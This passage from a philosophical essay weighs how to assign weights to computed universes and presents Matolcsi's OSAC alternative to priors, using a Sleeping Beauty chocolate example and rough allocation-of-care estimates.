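Computations on a fixed reference machine resemble Wallace's model with added weights. The programs form a tree in which each input bit splits a branch in two, and each new branch gets half the weight. The weights add up correctly, so this model avoids the contradiction. But the weights come from our decision to feed the machine fair coin tosses. And as with Wallace's detector, it would be hard to see why anything in your life should matter less if you learned that your universe had a 120-bit program rather than a 100-bit one.

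Describing quantum branches more finely changes the number of branches but not the weight of an outcome, which is why weight is a better guide than the number of branches. Weight doesn't have this advantage for computations, because describing the same computations with a different universal machine changes their weights by up to the factor that the invariance theorem allows.

For computations, an obvious counterpart to Measurement Neutrality is the axiom that an agent shouldn't care how we encode the worlds, as long as the worlds themselves are the same. Measurement Neutrality and the other axioms together lead to exactly one rule, but Müller's argument about renaming showed that this counterpart leads to none if we allow every computable encoding.

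Experiments don't supply weights for universes either. Physicists have compared the Born rule with the frequencies of outcomes in many measurements, but we have no record of how often universes with one set of laws occur compared with universes with another. If a computed universe contains quantum branches, its laws may provide weights for the outcomes inside it. An agent that compares it with a different kind of universe still needs a weight for each universe as a whole.

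### Letting go of probabilities

Matolcsi's essay sequence, *Probabilities and Infinities*, starts from similar difficulties and concludes that we should stop using probabilities for such questions. If a probability is the odds at which you would be indifferent to a bet, the probability depends on the prize. Ten dollars with hyperinflation may be worth less than one dollar without it, so bets for money give the wrong odds on hyperinflation.

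Prizes that people can enjoy bring in other judgements. Suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can have a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a piece with some fixed chance p. If two forgotten pieces are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If she only minds whether she gets chocolate at least once, the condition is

p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2 = 1/2,

which makes p about 0.38. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on how much she values repeated experiences.

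Matolcsi still uses probabilities for the weather and other ordinary matters, where people can agree on what they are betting. For questions about simulations or miracles, Matolcsi asks which action would lead to a better result by one's own values. A commenter objected that the flaws of particular priors don't discredit probability in general, and that how likely an event is and how one would bet on it are different ideas even if the numbers are the same. The objection seems right as a criticism of the argument from bets, but it doesn't supply the prior over worlds that an agent would need to keep using probabilities for questions about simulations or miracles.

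Matolcsi proposes replacing the prior with Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). You divide your care among many distributions, each of which is a way of weighting worlds and the moments within them. The value you can get from a distribution can't exceed the share of care you gave it. If you put 2% on a distribution over all of space and time in our universe, then filling the universe with joy would achieve 2% of everything you want. Learning that there are a hundred times as many stars would not raise this to 200%. The cap gives every distribution the same kind of scale, which fixes the exchange rate between weight and utility that behaviour alone does not determine. It also prevents a distribution with a tiny share from dominating a decision, even if the possible reward is infinite.

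Matolcsi puts only about 0.1% on distributions that favour mathematically simple worlds. The rest goes to other distributions, such as one that gives half its weight to the most dramatic possible world, a quarter to the next most dramatic, and so on. Matolcsi argues that this hardly makes a person's behaviour strange, because someone who sees an orderly, undramatic world has little influence over the dramatic ones.

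Matolcsi's calculation uses admittedly made-up numbers. People who see a simple-looking world can directly affect the 0.1% of their care that goes to simple worlds. They can affect dramatic worlds only if, for some hidden reason, acting in a simple-looking world is the way to influence them. For example, a god in the most dramatic world might raise its heirs in a dull one. Matolcsi gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then divides by four because they are unnatural. People can therefore affect about 0.025% of their total care by this route, against 0.1% directly, so the unusual distributions account for a fifth of their influence. Matolcsi lowers this share to a tenth because we seem to live at an especially important time for simple worlds, and then to 1% because nobody knows what would help the other worlds.

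OSAC also allows an agent to simply refuse to care about some features. If locators determined how much people count, a civilisation could make its members count for more by building the largest obelisk in the universe, because the obelisk would make them easier to describe. Matolcsi declines to care about the obelisk and sees no obligation to make a moral theory mathematically elegant. The same refusal would work against a machine with Bigfoot built into it.

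The choice of reference machine still has some effect, however. Some of the distributions Matolcsi favours weight universes by the number of bits needed to describe their laws, and that number depends on the language. These distributions belong to the group that ends up with 99% of the influence. Matolcsi would settle the exact weights, along with other questions about values, during a long period of reflection in a safer future. Until then, Matolcsi would rely on rough guesses and try to keep options open.
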